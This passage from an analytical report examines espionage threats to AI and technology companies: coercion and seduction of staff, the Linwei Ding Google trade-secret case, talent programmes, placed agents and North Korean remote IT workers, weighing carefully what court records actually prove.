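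The claims about Silicon Valley are harder to check. In October 2025, *The Times* of London reported that Chinese and Russian women were using sex and marriage to obtain technology secrets. James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises companies on risks from China, described large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. An unnamed former counterintelligence official described a Russian woman who had married an American aerospace worker as part of what he considered a lifelong operation. The requests could equally have come from fraudsters, and the marriage story included no name or court case to check.

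A *New York Times* investigation in December 2026 described a better-supported incident. According to IANS's summary, *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), an engineer in Google's AI division said that a woman approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was probably a spy. A second person confirmed his account, but this does not confirm that she was a spy. A member of the security team also estimated that suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. That estimate is hard to interpret without the underlying number, and the increase may simply reflect more reporting by nervous staff.

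### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was passing information to Beijing. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) adds that American investigators had discovered the relationship while watching her in a chip-smuggling inquiry. A week after the *Times* report, three House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang for a briefing. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) calls her "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence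 asset", a description based on the press reports, and adds no new evidence.

He acknowledged the affair to Nvidia, whose board opened an investigation. He resigned on 12 November, after reports of another alleged affair, with an employee, and returned on 23 November, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

China's embassy called the spying allegations groundless smears, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe its secrets or national security had been compromised. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her over alleged ties to China, although authorities there are investigating Megaspeed for suspected corporate fraud. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China and says she left more than a year ago (Viviani, 2026, *Megaspeed*).

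In a written statement to the House on 1 December, Jensen Huang said he did not believe he had given her sensitive data, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later he was firmer, telling the Senate Banking Committee that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026). He also said that he had not believed she was a spy, and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing, which is a warning to someone a foreign service may be targeting.

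He testified that they met in late 2023 at a dinner for new cloud customers and that the affair lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026). He had learned during 2024 that Megaspeed was under investigation. He had also held a security clearance but did not disclose the relationship to the government, and he said his lawyers had advised him that he did not need to. In the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he places that advice after the *New York Times* report, so it cannot explain why he did not disclose the relationship earlier.

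After Huang's testimony, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out that spies influence people as well as collect secrets, and that Huang had been lobbying for looser export controls during the affair. However, Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want the Chinese market, so the lobbying is weak evidence that anyone steered him.

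Others doubt the spy story. Shum (2026), in *Alice Huang*, argues from Huang's business record that she was more likely a commercial fixer who fronted for hidden investors. CBS News reports in *Bessent says we "need answers" on role Nvidia played* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested she was "kind of a canard" and said the government needed answers about Nvidia's role in chips reaching China. But a fixer could also work for an intelligence service, and chip smuggling would not prove that anyone stole secrets.

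The intelligence agencies have not published their evidence, and no court has found that she spied. Nobody has shown publicly that a service directed the relationship or that she obtained anything confidential through it. It is also unclear whether there is a counterintelligence case. President Trump said in November that the FBI was investigating. But Jim Himes, the Democrat due to lead the House intelligence committee, said later that month that Congress did not know what ties she had to China's security ministry, or whether the FBI had opened a counterintelligence inquiry into her. The source for his remarks is *В конгрессе признали, что не имеют данных о связях Элис Хуанг* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT.

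### Whether coerced sources are less reliable

The usual argument against coercion is that a frightened source does as little as possible, may invent material and will look for a way out. Sebold fits this pattern, but Vassall supplied naval secrets for about seven years, and the British caught him only after defectors provided leads. The KGB also paid him, and he came to enjoy the money, so fear was not his only reason to continue.

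The biggest difference between the two men was in the consequences of confessing. Sebold could go to a consulate and ask for help, while Vassall would have had to admit to a crime and lose his career. Coerced sources are probably less reliable when they have somewhere safe to go, and an intelligence service will try to convince them that they don't.

Reliability also depends on the task. A service that wants someone to copy a file of model weights or open a door needs obedience only once, and it can soon check whether the weights run. But a researcher describing a training method from memory can leave out a crucial step, and the service may waste months before noticing. Coercion therefore works better for stealing files and gaining physical access than for acquiring an expert's know-how through long conversations.

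### What an employer can do

A company can encourage staff to come forward by promising that nobody will lose their job for promptly reporting a threat, an affair or a foolish payment. It can also provide a confidential contact outside the person's own management and a lawyer who represents only the employee. Sir Geoffrey Harrison, Britain's ambassador in Moscow, reported in 1968 that the KGB had photographed him with a Russian maid. Reporting it ended the KGB's hold over him, but London recalled him. Staff who expect similar treatment may stay silent, so the promise has to be credible.

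Moving the person temporarily to less sensitive work, on full pay, can help too. They can then truthfully tell whoever is threatening them that they no longer have access. The move may not end the threat, and it will feel like a punishment unless the company guarantees that they can return to their old work.

Relatives are harder to help. An employer can pay for legal advice, support visa applications and help a family to move before a crisis, but it cannot lift an exit ban or free a prisoner. Only governments can negotiate exit bans and releases, so the company needs a government contact before a relative is detained or barred from leaving. According to IANS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told American agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, including help with vetting staff. Vetting may identify an employee with parents in a hostile state, but it does not protect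 the parents.

Current advice on seduction is mostly about strangers. Guidance from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranges from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, and some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. None of this would have applied to a married chief executive who met a customer at his own company's dinner. A rule that everyone, including the chief executive, must disclose a close relationship with a customer or supplier would have given the company a reason to ask questions without first deciding whether anyone was a spy.

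## Insiders who act on their own and insiders who serve a state

David Zheng, Ahmad Abouammo and John Vassall each received requests from someone from a foreign state. Many insiders who steal from technology companies receive no such requests. They copy files to start a business or impress a new employer, and a foreign government becomes involved late or not at all.

### Sources, volunteers and hopeful thieves

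A tasked source collects what a case officer asks for, as when Xu Yanjun sent Zheng a list of questions about fan blades. A volunteer offers secrets to a foreign state unprompted. If the state's intelligence service accepts, it will usually start asking for particular things, and the volunteer becomes a tasked source too. A thief who hopes for a later reward has no contact with any service. He takes the files and counts on a government grant or a state-owned customer to profit from them.

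The employer may lose the same files in each case, but the cases differ greatly in what they show about a state's capabilities. A tasked source shows that a service can identify the right employee, recruit him and direct him to a particular secret, which it could presumably do again at another company. A service that benefits from a volunteer only has to recognise a good offer and keep him safe, and it can't produce another volunteer when it needs something else. The hopeful thief shows how well his employer guards its files, but almost nothing about any service. Counting every theft with a Chinese buyer as a Chinese intelligence operation therefore overstates the MSS's abilities and probably understates how much an ordinary employee can take without help.

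Ties to a country don't by themselves show that an insider acted on its government's instructions. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors have argued that the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room has "ties to Saudi Arabia".

### What American prosecutors must prove about a government

Theft of trade secrets is a crime even when no government is involved. Prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that its secrecy gave it value and its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. They must also show that the defendant knowingly took it without permission, intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

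Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or its "instrumentality", which means an organisation that a government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A state-owned chipmaker can qualify. In principle, a person can commit the offence without the government ever knowing. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, made this explicit in the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who took AI secrets from Google. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports his ruling that the government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, and that the thief need not have disclosed anything to it. The benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic.

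Acting as an unregistered foreign agent is the offence that most closely matches being tasked by a state. Prosecutors must prove that the person agreed to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, without notifying the Attorney General, but not that the person stole anything. A jury convicted Abouammo of this offence. Evidence of direction tends to be instructions and money, as with Liren Lai and Yuance Chen, who pleaded guilty over attempts to recruit American military personnel for Chinese intelligence. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* reports a $10,000 cash drop in January 2022 and an instruction to Lai in May 2025 to help with another payment of about $20,000.

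A conviction for economic espionage could therefore describe a tasked source, a volunteer or a hopeful thief. A conviction for theft doesn't rule out a link to a state, because prosecutors often choose the charge they can prove most easily. Proving such a link may also mean charging a defendant who is out of reach. The state-owned Pangang companies spent years disputing whether American prosecutors had validly served them with summonses, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts, and the Justice Department eventually dropped the case permanently.

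### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped Google's data centres efficiently run graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs for those data centres.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied material from internal documents at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted it into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google logged file transfers, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

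Estimates of how much was taken grew during the case. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and at trial the government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors singled out 105 of the documents, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports. The Justice Department's figure of "more than two thousand pages" probably counts only the pages that contained trade secrets.

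The seven categories of trade secret covered Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, the machines and software built around them, Google's GPU systems, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the categories was model weights. Together they described much of how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A thief would still need to buy or manufacture the chips but could avoid years of design mistakes.

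Ding had commercial plans from early on. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about a post as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped Rongshu raise money there. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at a conference held by MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had taken a stake in the company. A few days later he circulated a company document that described Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

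### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within a week. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and didn't intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the files he had taken in 2022 and 2023. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

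The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

Google searched Ding's earlier network activity only after it learned of the Beijing presentation on about 29 December. It then found the year of uploads, 19 months after the first upload. Investigators also checked footage from the entrance to his building and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at the office.

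Google had an automatic alert for accounts that log in from one place while the owner's badge opens a door in another, so the badge trick could have exposed him. Prosecutors did not say whether the alert went off. They also did not explain why Google caught the December uploads within days but missed the earlier ones for so long, even though it had records of both. The presentation gave investigators a reason to look at the earlier uploads, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

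### The verdict and what remains of it

Prosecutors initially charged Ding only with theft and added economic espionage in February 2025. Their evidence of a link to the Chinese state came mostly from the autumn of 2023. He cited national AI policies in a presentation to investors. In an application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities, he wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from December discussed selling to government agencies and universities. The government also argued that he meant to help one state-controlled body with an AI supercomputer and another with custom chips.

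Ding's lawyer argued that the documents did not qualify as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage.

Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges since at least April 2025, when he said at a hearing that he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would have left the case alone if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. After the trial he focused on timing, because the jury had convicted Ding of thefts that ended in April 2023 and the evidence of his interest in state partners came about five months later. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that the download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not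 presented the download to the jury as a theft.

On 29 June, Chhabria refused to order a new trial but put off deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

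On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The size of the fine is unclear. Miller reports $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), while Business Today reports $25,000 in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

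That month the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities, which it accused of taking part in or supporting the theft. The law it used covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government was involved. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports the January espionage verdict but not that the judge had overturned it, so a reader who knew the case only from the sanctions would think a court had linked Ding to the Chinese government.

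### Whether anyone directed him

The public record shows no intelligence service directing Ding, and it mentions no case officer, secret payments or lists of wanted files. Judge Chhabria found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge him as a foreign agent. He was acquitted of economic espionage because they failed to prove that he knew or intended that the Chinese state would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the acquittal to a failure to prove that he was working for China, which would have been harder to prove and which the charge did not require.

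Prosecutors might have kept classified evidence out of court. But they had Ding's devices and cloud accounts, and because they were struggling to establish any government link, they had every reason to use what they found. His behaviour also fits a founder better than a spy. A service with a source inside Google's data-centre team would probably want him to stay there, and would be unlikely to want him on stage in Beijing. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

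The case is still relevant to what an intelligence service could do. An untrained man working alone copied confidential designs for almost a year from Google, which monitored transfers, recorded badge scans and employed analysts to look for suspicious behaviour. A service that recruited someone with the same access could also tell the recruit which files mattered, and could expect to do at least as well unless Google has since fixed the weaknesses in its security.

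### A volunteer betrayed by his offer

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, is a clear case of a volunteer. In April 2020 he mailed a foreign government a package containing sample documents about submarine reactors and instructions for contacting him secretly. Officials of that country, which the *New York Times* later identified as Brazil, gave the package to the FBI that December, and an FBI employee wrote back posing as a representative of that government.

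Toebbe was wary, so the FBI arranged for a signal at the country's premises in Washington to reassure him. He then left memory cards at agreed hiding places, one card inside half a peanut butter sandwich, while his wife kept watch. The FBI paid him about $100,000 in cryptocurrency before arresting the couple in October 2021. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate restricted nuclear data, and he received more than 19 years in prison. No foreign service had tasked or paid him. His sentence was long compared with Ding's, which reflects the protection American law gives nuclear secrets.

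He told his supposed buyers that he had collected the material over several years, carrying it past security a few pages at a time. The Navy apparently missed this, and he failed because he had to approach a buyer. Volunteers are most exposed when they first make contact, since the recipient may report them or, if it is an intelligence service, suspect a trap. But volunteers whose offers succeed stay out of court, sometimes for a long time. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, offered his services to the KGB by letter in 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2001.

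### Files that went to Iran and Russia

In February 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, sisters who had worked as engineers at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, an engineer at another technology company. The indictment accuses them of taking trade secrets, including material on processor security and cryptography, and moving some of it to Iran. Prosecutors allege that Samaneh sent hundreds of Google files to an outside messaging platform. They also allege that she photographed her husband's work screen about two dozen times the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and that one of her devices opened the pictures there. All three are presumed innocent.

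They face charges of trade secret theft and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. Even if all the allegations are true, they show where the files went, but not whether anyone in the Iranian government asked for them or saw them. The alleged photographs matter to employers because a system that monitors file transfers cannot detect someone photographing a screen with a phone.

In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, to three years in prison for sending sensitive chip-industry files to a contact in Russia. Sanctions prohibited such technical help whoever the contact was, so prosecutors did not have to prove that a state had directed the employee. That made the conviction easier to obtain, but it also makes the case less useful as evidence about Russian intelligence.

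### How talent programmes reward theft without ordering it

A talent programme is a government scheme that pays scientists and engineers to bring their expertise to a country. China's programmes offer salaries, research funds, laboratory space and other benefits. Many countries recruit experts trained abroad, and most applicants steal nothing.

Officials announce the fields they want, applicants propose projects, and reviewers choose among them. An engineer competing for the money has an advantage if he can promise a product that already works, and the product he knows best belongs to his employer. The quickest way to deliver it is to take the designs, so nobody has to tell him to. The state pays for what he brings, and he bears the legal risk. In his 2025 ruling, Judge Chhabria distinguished between intending to benefit China's government and Ding "benefiting himself through an opportunity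 PRC was providing".

An application can still help to prove economic espionage if it was made around the time of the theft. In 2021 a jury convicted Xiaorong You, a former Coca-Cola chemist, of that offence for stealing formulas for drink-can coatings, and an appeal court upheld her convictions in 2023. She had sought Chinese government talent funding for a coatings venture around the time she copied the files. Ding's application, by contrast, came months after the thefts he was convicted of.

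Prosecutors may also decide that they don't need to prove a link to a state talent programme. Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, including technology for detecting missile launches. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, announced a sentence of 46 months. Gong had applied to Chinese talent programmes repeatedly over several years, but he pleaded guilty to a single count of theft of trade secrets, which didn't require proof of any connection to the Chinese government.

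A talent programme gives a state less control over what technology it acquires than a recruited source does. The state gets whatever applicants happen to have, and officials can't send someone back for a missing file after he has resigned. The programme could be more useful to an intelligence service as a list of potential recruits. Each application identifies an engineer, describes what he knows and shows that he wants something from the state, which is much of what a case officer would otherwise have to find out.

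## Agents placed in an organisation before they are needed

In placement, an intelligence service gets its own agent hired by a company instead of approaching the company's existing staff. The employer has no chance to notice a stranger's flattering message or a gradual series of requests, because the service recruited the agent elsewhere, perhaps years earlier. But the service has to wait, and it pays for someone who may lose interest, fail the interview or end up in the wrong department.

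An intelligence service can place an agent in three ways. It may train a student or young engineer for a useful sector and choose the employer later. This person applies under their own name with real qualifications and hides only whom they serve. The service may also send one of its own officers under a false identity, with an invented childhood and forged or fraudulently obtained papers. Or it may recruit someone at the start of a career they would have pursued anyway, and wait while they rise. Outsiders often find it hard to tell how much of a career the service planned and how much was luck.

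### Engineers in California

Prosecutors presented Chi Mak as someone China had sent. He was born in China, moved to the United States in the late 1970s and became an engineer at Power Paragon, a defence contractor that supplied the US Navy. Contacts in China told him which present and future warship systems to collect information on, according to Marine Link's *Engineer Sentenced For Trying To Steal Navy Secrets* (2008). The FBI arrested him in late 2005 after stopping his brother and sister-in-law, who were about to fly to China with encrypted copies of naval documents. A court sentenced him to 293 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008).

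The evidence that Mak spied is stronger than the evidence that China placed him. Prosecutors said he had admitted that China sent him to work his way into the defence industry. But investigators did not record the jail interview in which he supposedly confessed, and Mak disputed their account of it. The jury did not need to decide when he started spying.

The court record doesn't really support describing Dongfan "Greg" Chung as a sleeper agent, as is sometimes done. According to the appeal opinion in his case, *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), he joined Boeing in 1964 and spent most of his career there or at Rockwell, mainly analysing stresses on the front section of the space shuttle. His earliest contact with China in the record was in 1979, when he sent a professor some engineering course materials, a book and magazine articles. The opinion doesn't describe what he sent as classified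 documents, though Winton and Jarvie do. By 1985 Chinese aviation companies were giving him lists of questions, and he was offering shuttle information they hadn't requested. He therefore began as a volunteer, became a tasked source, and was a placed agent only from 2003, when he came out of retirement to help Boeing evaluate the crash of the shuttle Columbia.

In 1987 a Chinese aviation official wrote to Chung, suggesting cover stories for a trip to China and recommending Mak as the safest channel for passing information. The FBI found the letter in Mak's home 19 years later. It had also found a list of questions about aviation there. Mak had no access to aviation information, and the FBI suspected that the list was for Chung. Sharing a channel saves an intelligence service effort, but losing one agent can then expose another.

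Investigators found more than 300,000 pages of company documents at Chung's home, about 250,000 of them in binders under the house. Shortly before a trip to China in 2002, he had downloaded over 500 shuttle specifications and used correction fluid to cover user names, dates or other markings on more than a third of them. He told investigators he planned to write a book. The page count doesn't measure how much China received, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that he delivered anything in his last years at Boeing. Prosecutors identified six documents as trade secrets.

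He received 188 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* calls him a Chinese agent for more than three decades, but the evidence from the letters and the search covers only 27 years, even if the count starts with the parcel of course materials.

### An analyst and a scientist

Ana Montes became useful to Cuban intelligence much sooner. It recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and in 1985 she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She worked there as an analyst for 16 years, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage Activities* (2005). She became one of the government's leading Cuba specialists and received an award from the deputy director of central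 intelligence. She memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home, so guards searching her bag would have found nothing.

The FBI arrested her in September 2001. She pleaded guilty, was sentenced to 25 years in prison and was released in 2023. American prosecutors have accused a fellow graduate student of introducing her to Cuban intelligence officers. That woman moved to Sweden and has not stood trial.

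Marcus Klingberg, an epidemiologist, spied for the Soviet Union from inside Israel's secret biological research institute. JTA reports that, by his own account, a pro-Soviet Israeli recruited him in the early 1950s, before he joined the institute in 1957. He became its deputy scientific director. He refused Soviet money and said he had acted out of conviction, although some of his interrogators believed that the KGB had blackmailed him over an unfinished medical degree.

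Israel's security service, Shin Bet, had suspected Klingberg since the 1960s. In 1983 the KGB told one of its agents to re-establish contact with him, but that agent had been working for Israel since 1972. According to The Jerusalem Post, investigators told Klingberg that his expertise was urgently needed for a disaster abroad, and arrested him on the supposed journey to the airport. The newspaper dates the arrest to 1 December, while *Marcus Klingberg*, an obituary in the medical journal *The BMJ*, gives 19 January. He had left the institute about seven years earlier, so his arrest came too late to protect most of what he knew. He was sentenced to 20 years and served the last five under house arrest.

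RAND uses Klingberg as an example of "candidate placement", in which a state employs and trains people before they join an organisation and helps them become strong candidates. But he was already an established epidemiologist when the Soviets recruited him, and nothing suggests that they trained him for the post. Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer, is a better example, because Soviet intelligence recruited him soon after he left Cambridge and encouraged him to look for government work. RAND's third example, the Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin, is the weakest. A judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, and the case did not establish that anyone had placed her at Motorola. Montes fits RAND's category better than Klingberg or Jin, but RAND lists her under bribes and cooperation.

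### Russians at Microsoft and The Hague

Two weeks after the FBI arrested ten Russian illegals in 2010, the United States deported another Russian, Alexey Karetnikov, under immigration law. He was in his early twenties and had tested software at Microsoft for about nine months. Officials linked him to the same investigation but said he had not obtained any secrets. He had had little time to reach anything valuable in such a junior job. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, so the link remains an accusation. The press treated him as another illegal, although he seems to have used his own name. If the officials were right, he was closer to a trained candidate than to an officer with an invented past.

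Sergey Cherkasov spent about ten years posing as a Brazilian called Viktor Muller Ferreira, and earned degrees in Dublin and at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. In April 2022 he flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had just opened an investigation into the war in Ukraine. Dutch intelligence identified him as a GRU officer, and the authorities sent him back to Brazil. A Brazilian court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for using false documents, and another court later cut the sentence to about five. American prosecutors charged him in 2023 with acting as a foreign agent, but he has not stood trial there. Russia says he is a wanted drug trafficker.

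The court's own selection process accepted Cherkasov, whose degrees were real although his Brazilian identity was false. When he began building that identity, nobody could have known how much Russia would want a source at the court in 2022. He must have applied before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the timing was partly luck. Even so, an all-purpose CV let the GRU pursue a target it probably had not chosen when he started.

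These cases make placement look more successful than it is, because agents who quietly give up rarely become known. *Soviet Espionage in Israel, 1973–1991* (2015) gives a better idea of the failure rate. After the Soviet Union lost its embassy in Tel Aviv in 1967, the KGB pressed hundreds of Jewish emigrants into agreeing to spy in exchange for permission for their families to leave. Most abandoned the task once they arrived. A few built careers and gained some access to military secrets, but they generally failed to reach Israel's most senior decision makers. The KGB's best source at that level was a former Mossad officer who volunteered. Willing recruits would probably do better than the emigrants, who had agreed under duress and had little reason to keep their promise, but a service would still need many more candidates than it expected to use.

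### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has shown that a state can get large numbers of people hired at foreign companies if it isn't particular about which companies. It has skilled IT workers apply for remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government, so they fit the definition of a placed agent only loosely. But they are already serving a state when the company hires them and gives them a login.

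In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices over schemes that affected more than 70 American companies. Agents also targeted more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. A laptop farm is a home or office where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that workers overseas can control them. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege the two arrested Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from companies in 17 states, including cybersecurity companies. The charges have not yet been tested in court.

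Several earlier cases have ended in guilty pleas:

| Facilitators | American companies affected | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | More than 300 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | 108 and 92 months |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince (separate schemes) | Nearly 70 in total | 18 months each |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | 60 months |

The company totals should not be added together, because some companies may appear in more than one case. They also include only the schemes that investigators found.

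The method works because each check covers only part of the deception. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* describes how Didenko sold North Korean workers the stolen identities of real Americans. An employer that runs a criminal record check on such a name gets a genuine record belonging to someone else. The company then posts a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice connects it to the internet so that the new employee seems to be working from home. Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman also filled out identity forms for the workers.

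Apparently legitimate businesses backed some of the workers. The Wangs set up shell companies with no employees, which made the workers appear to be affiliated with American firms. Prince supplied "certified" IT workers through his own company, although he knew they were abroad and using false identities, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Because he was part of the conspiracy, customers could not rely on him to vet the workers.

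Video interviews don't reliably expose impostors. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise scams, said that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check. He had used a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 caught him after its security software raised an alarm on the day his laptop began loading malware.

Some workers took data as well as wages. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, workers in the Wangs' scheme gained access to source code and other sensitive data. One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, an overseas conspirator accessed its files without authorisation and took export-controlled technical data. The victim companies incurred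 at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other costs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Greig (2026), *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, said that North Korean workers also use stolen data to extort money from employers.

Nothing in the published account suggests that North Korea chose the Californian contractor because the company worked on AI. It may just have been one of the companies that offered North Korean workers jobs. But an intelligence service looking for secrets could use the same method and be more selective about where its workers applied.

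A stolen identity would be harder to use when applying for a research post at a frontier AI company. The field is small, and an interviewer may know the applicant's doctoral supervisor or have read their papers, so a stolen name with no research behind it would attract attention. The method seems more dangerous at a contractor or software supplier that hires remotely and has access to the AI company's systems.

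### Is placement too slow for AI?

Suppose an intelligence service recruited a student who was starting a doctorate in machine learning in autumn 2018. The doctorate takes five years and a first job another two. Moving to a frontier company and joining a sensitive project takes about one more year, so the student becomes useful in late 2026. In 2018, Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a predecessor of today's chatbots.

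The methods would have changed even more than the companies. If the computing power needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, it would have halved 12 times in eight years, to about one four-thousandth of the original amount. Almost any specific technique the service had wanted in 2018 would be obsolete.

The wait is much shorter if the service recruits the person later:

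| When the service recruits the person | Steps before useful access | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a doctorate | Doctorate (5 years), first job (2), move and new project (1) | 8 years |
| End of a doctorate | First job (2), move and new project (1) | 3 years |
| During a first job elsewhere | Move and new project (1) | 1 year |

These durations are assumptions. Frontier companies hire some people straight after a doctorate and others without one, which could shorten the wait by years. But a cautious company might keep a newcomer away from its best work for more than a year.

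RAND argues that this need not take too long, because many organisations select candidates by similar criteria. Instead of training someone for a particular company, a state can take a person it trained long ago, make small adjustments and send them to whichever company has become important. The waiting is already over by then, so only the last row of the table matters. Someone with good publications and strong programming skills can also apply to several AI companies at once, so a rejection from one does little harm to the operation.

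Rapid change makes a placed agent more attractive in one respect. Stolen documents go out of date, but an employee keeps hearing about new methods as colleagues develop them, and about the experiments that failed. The service can therefore place an agent in 2018 without knowing what it will want to steal in 2026.

But RAND's reply depends on a state already having suitable people in reserve. No court case has established that a state trained an AI researcher and placed them in a frontier company. The lack of a case is only weak evidence that this has never happened, because Montes went undetected for 16 years inside an intelligence agency. But without one, the size of any such reserve is guesswork.

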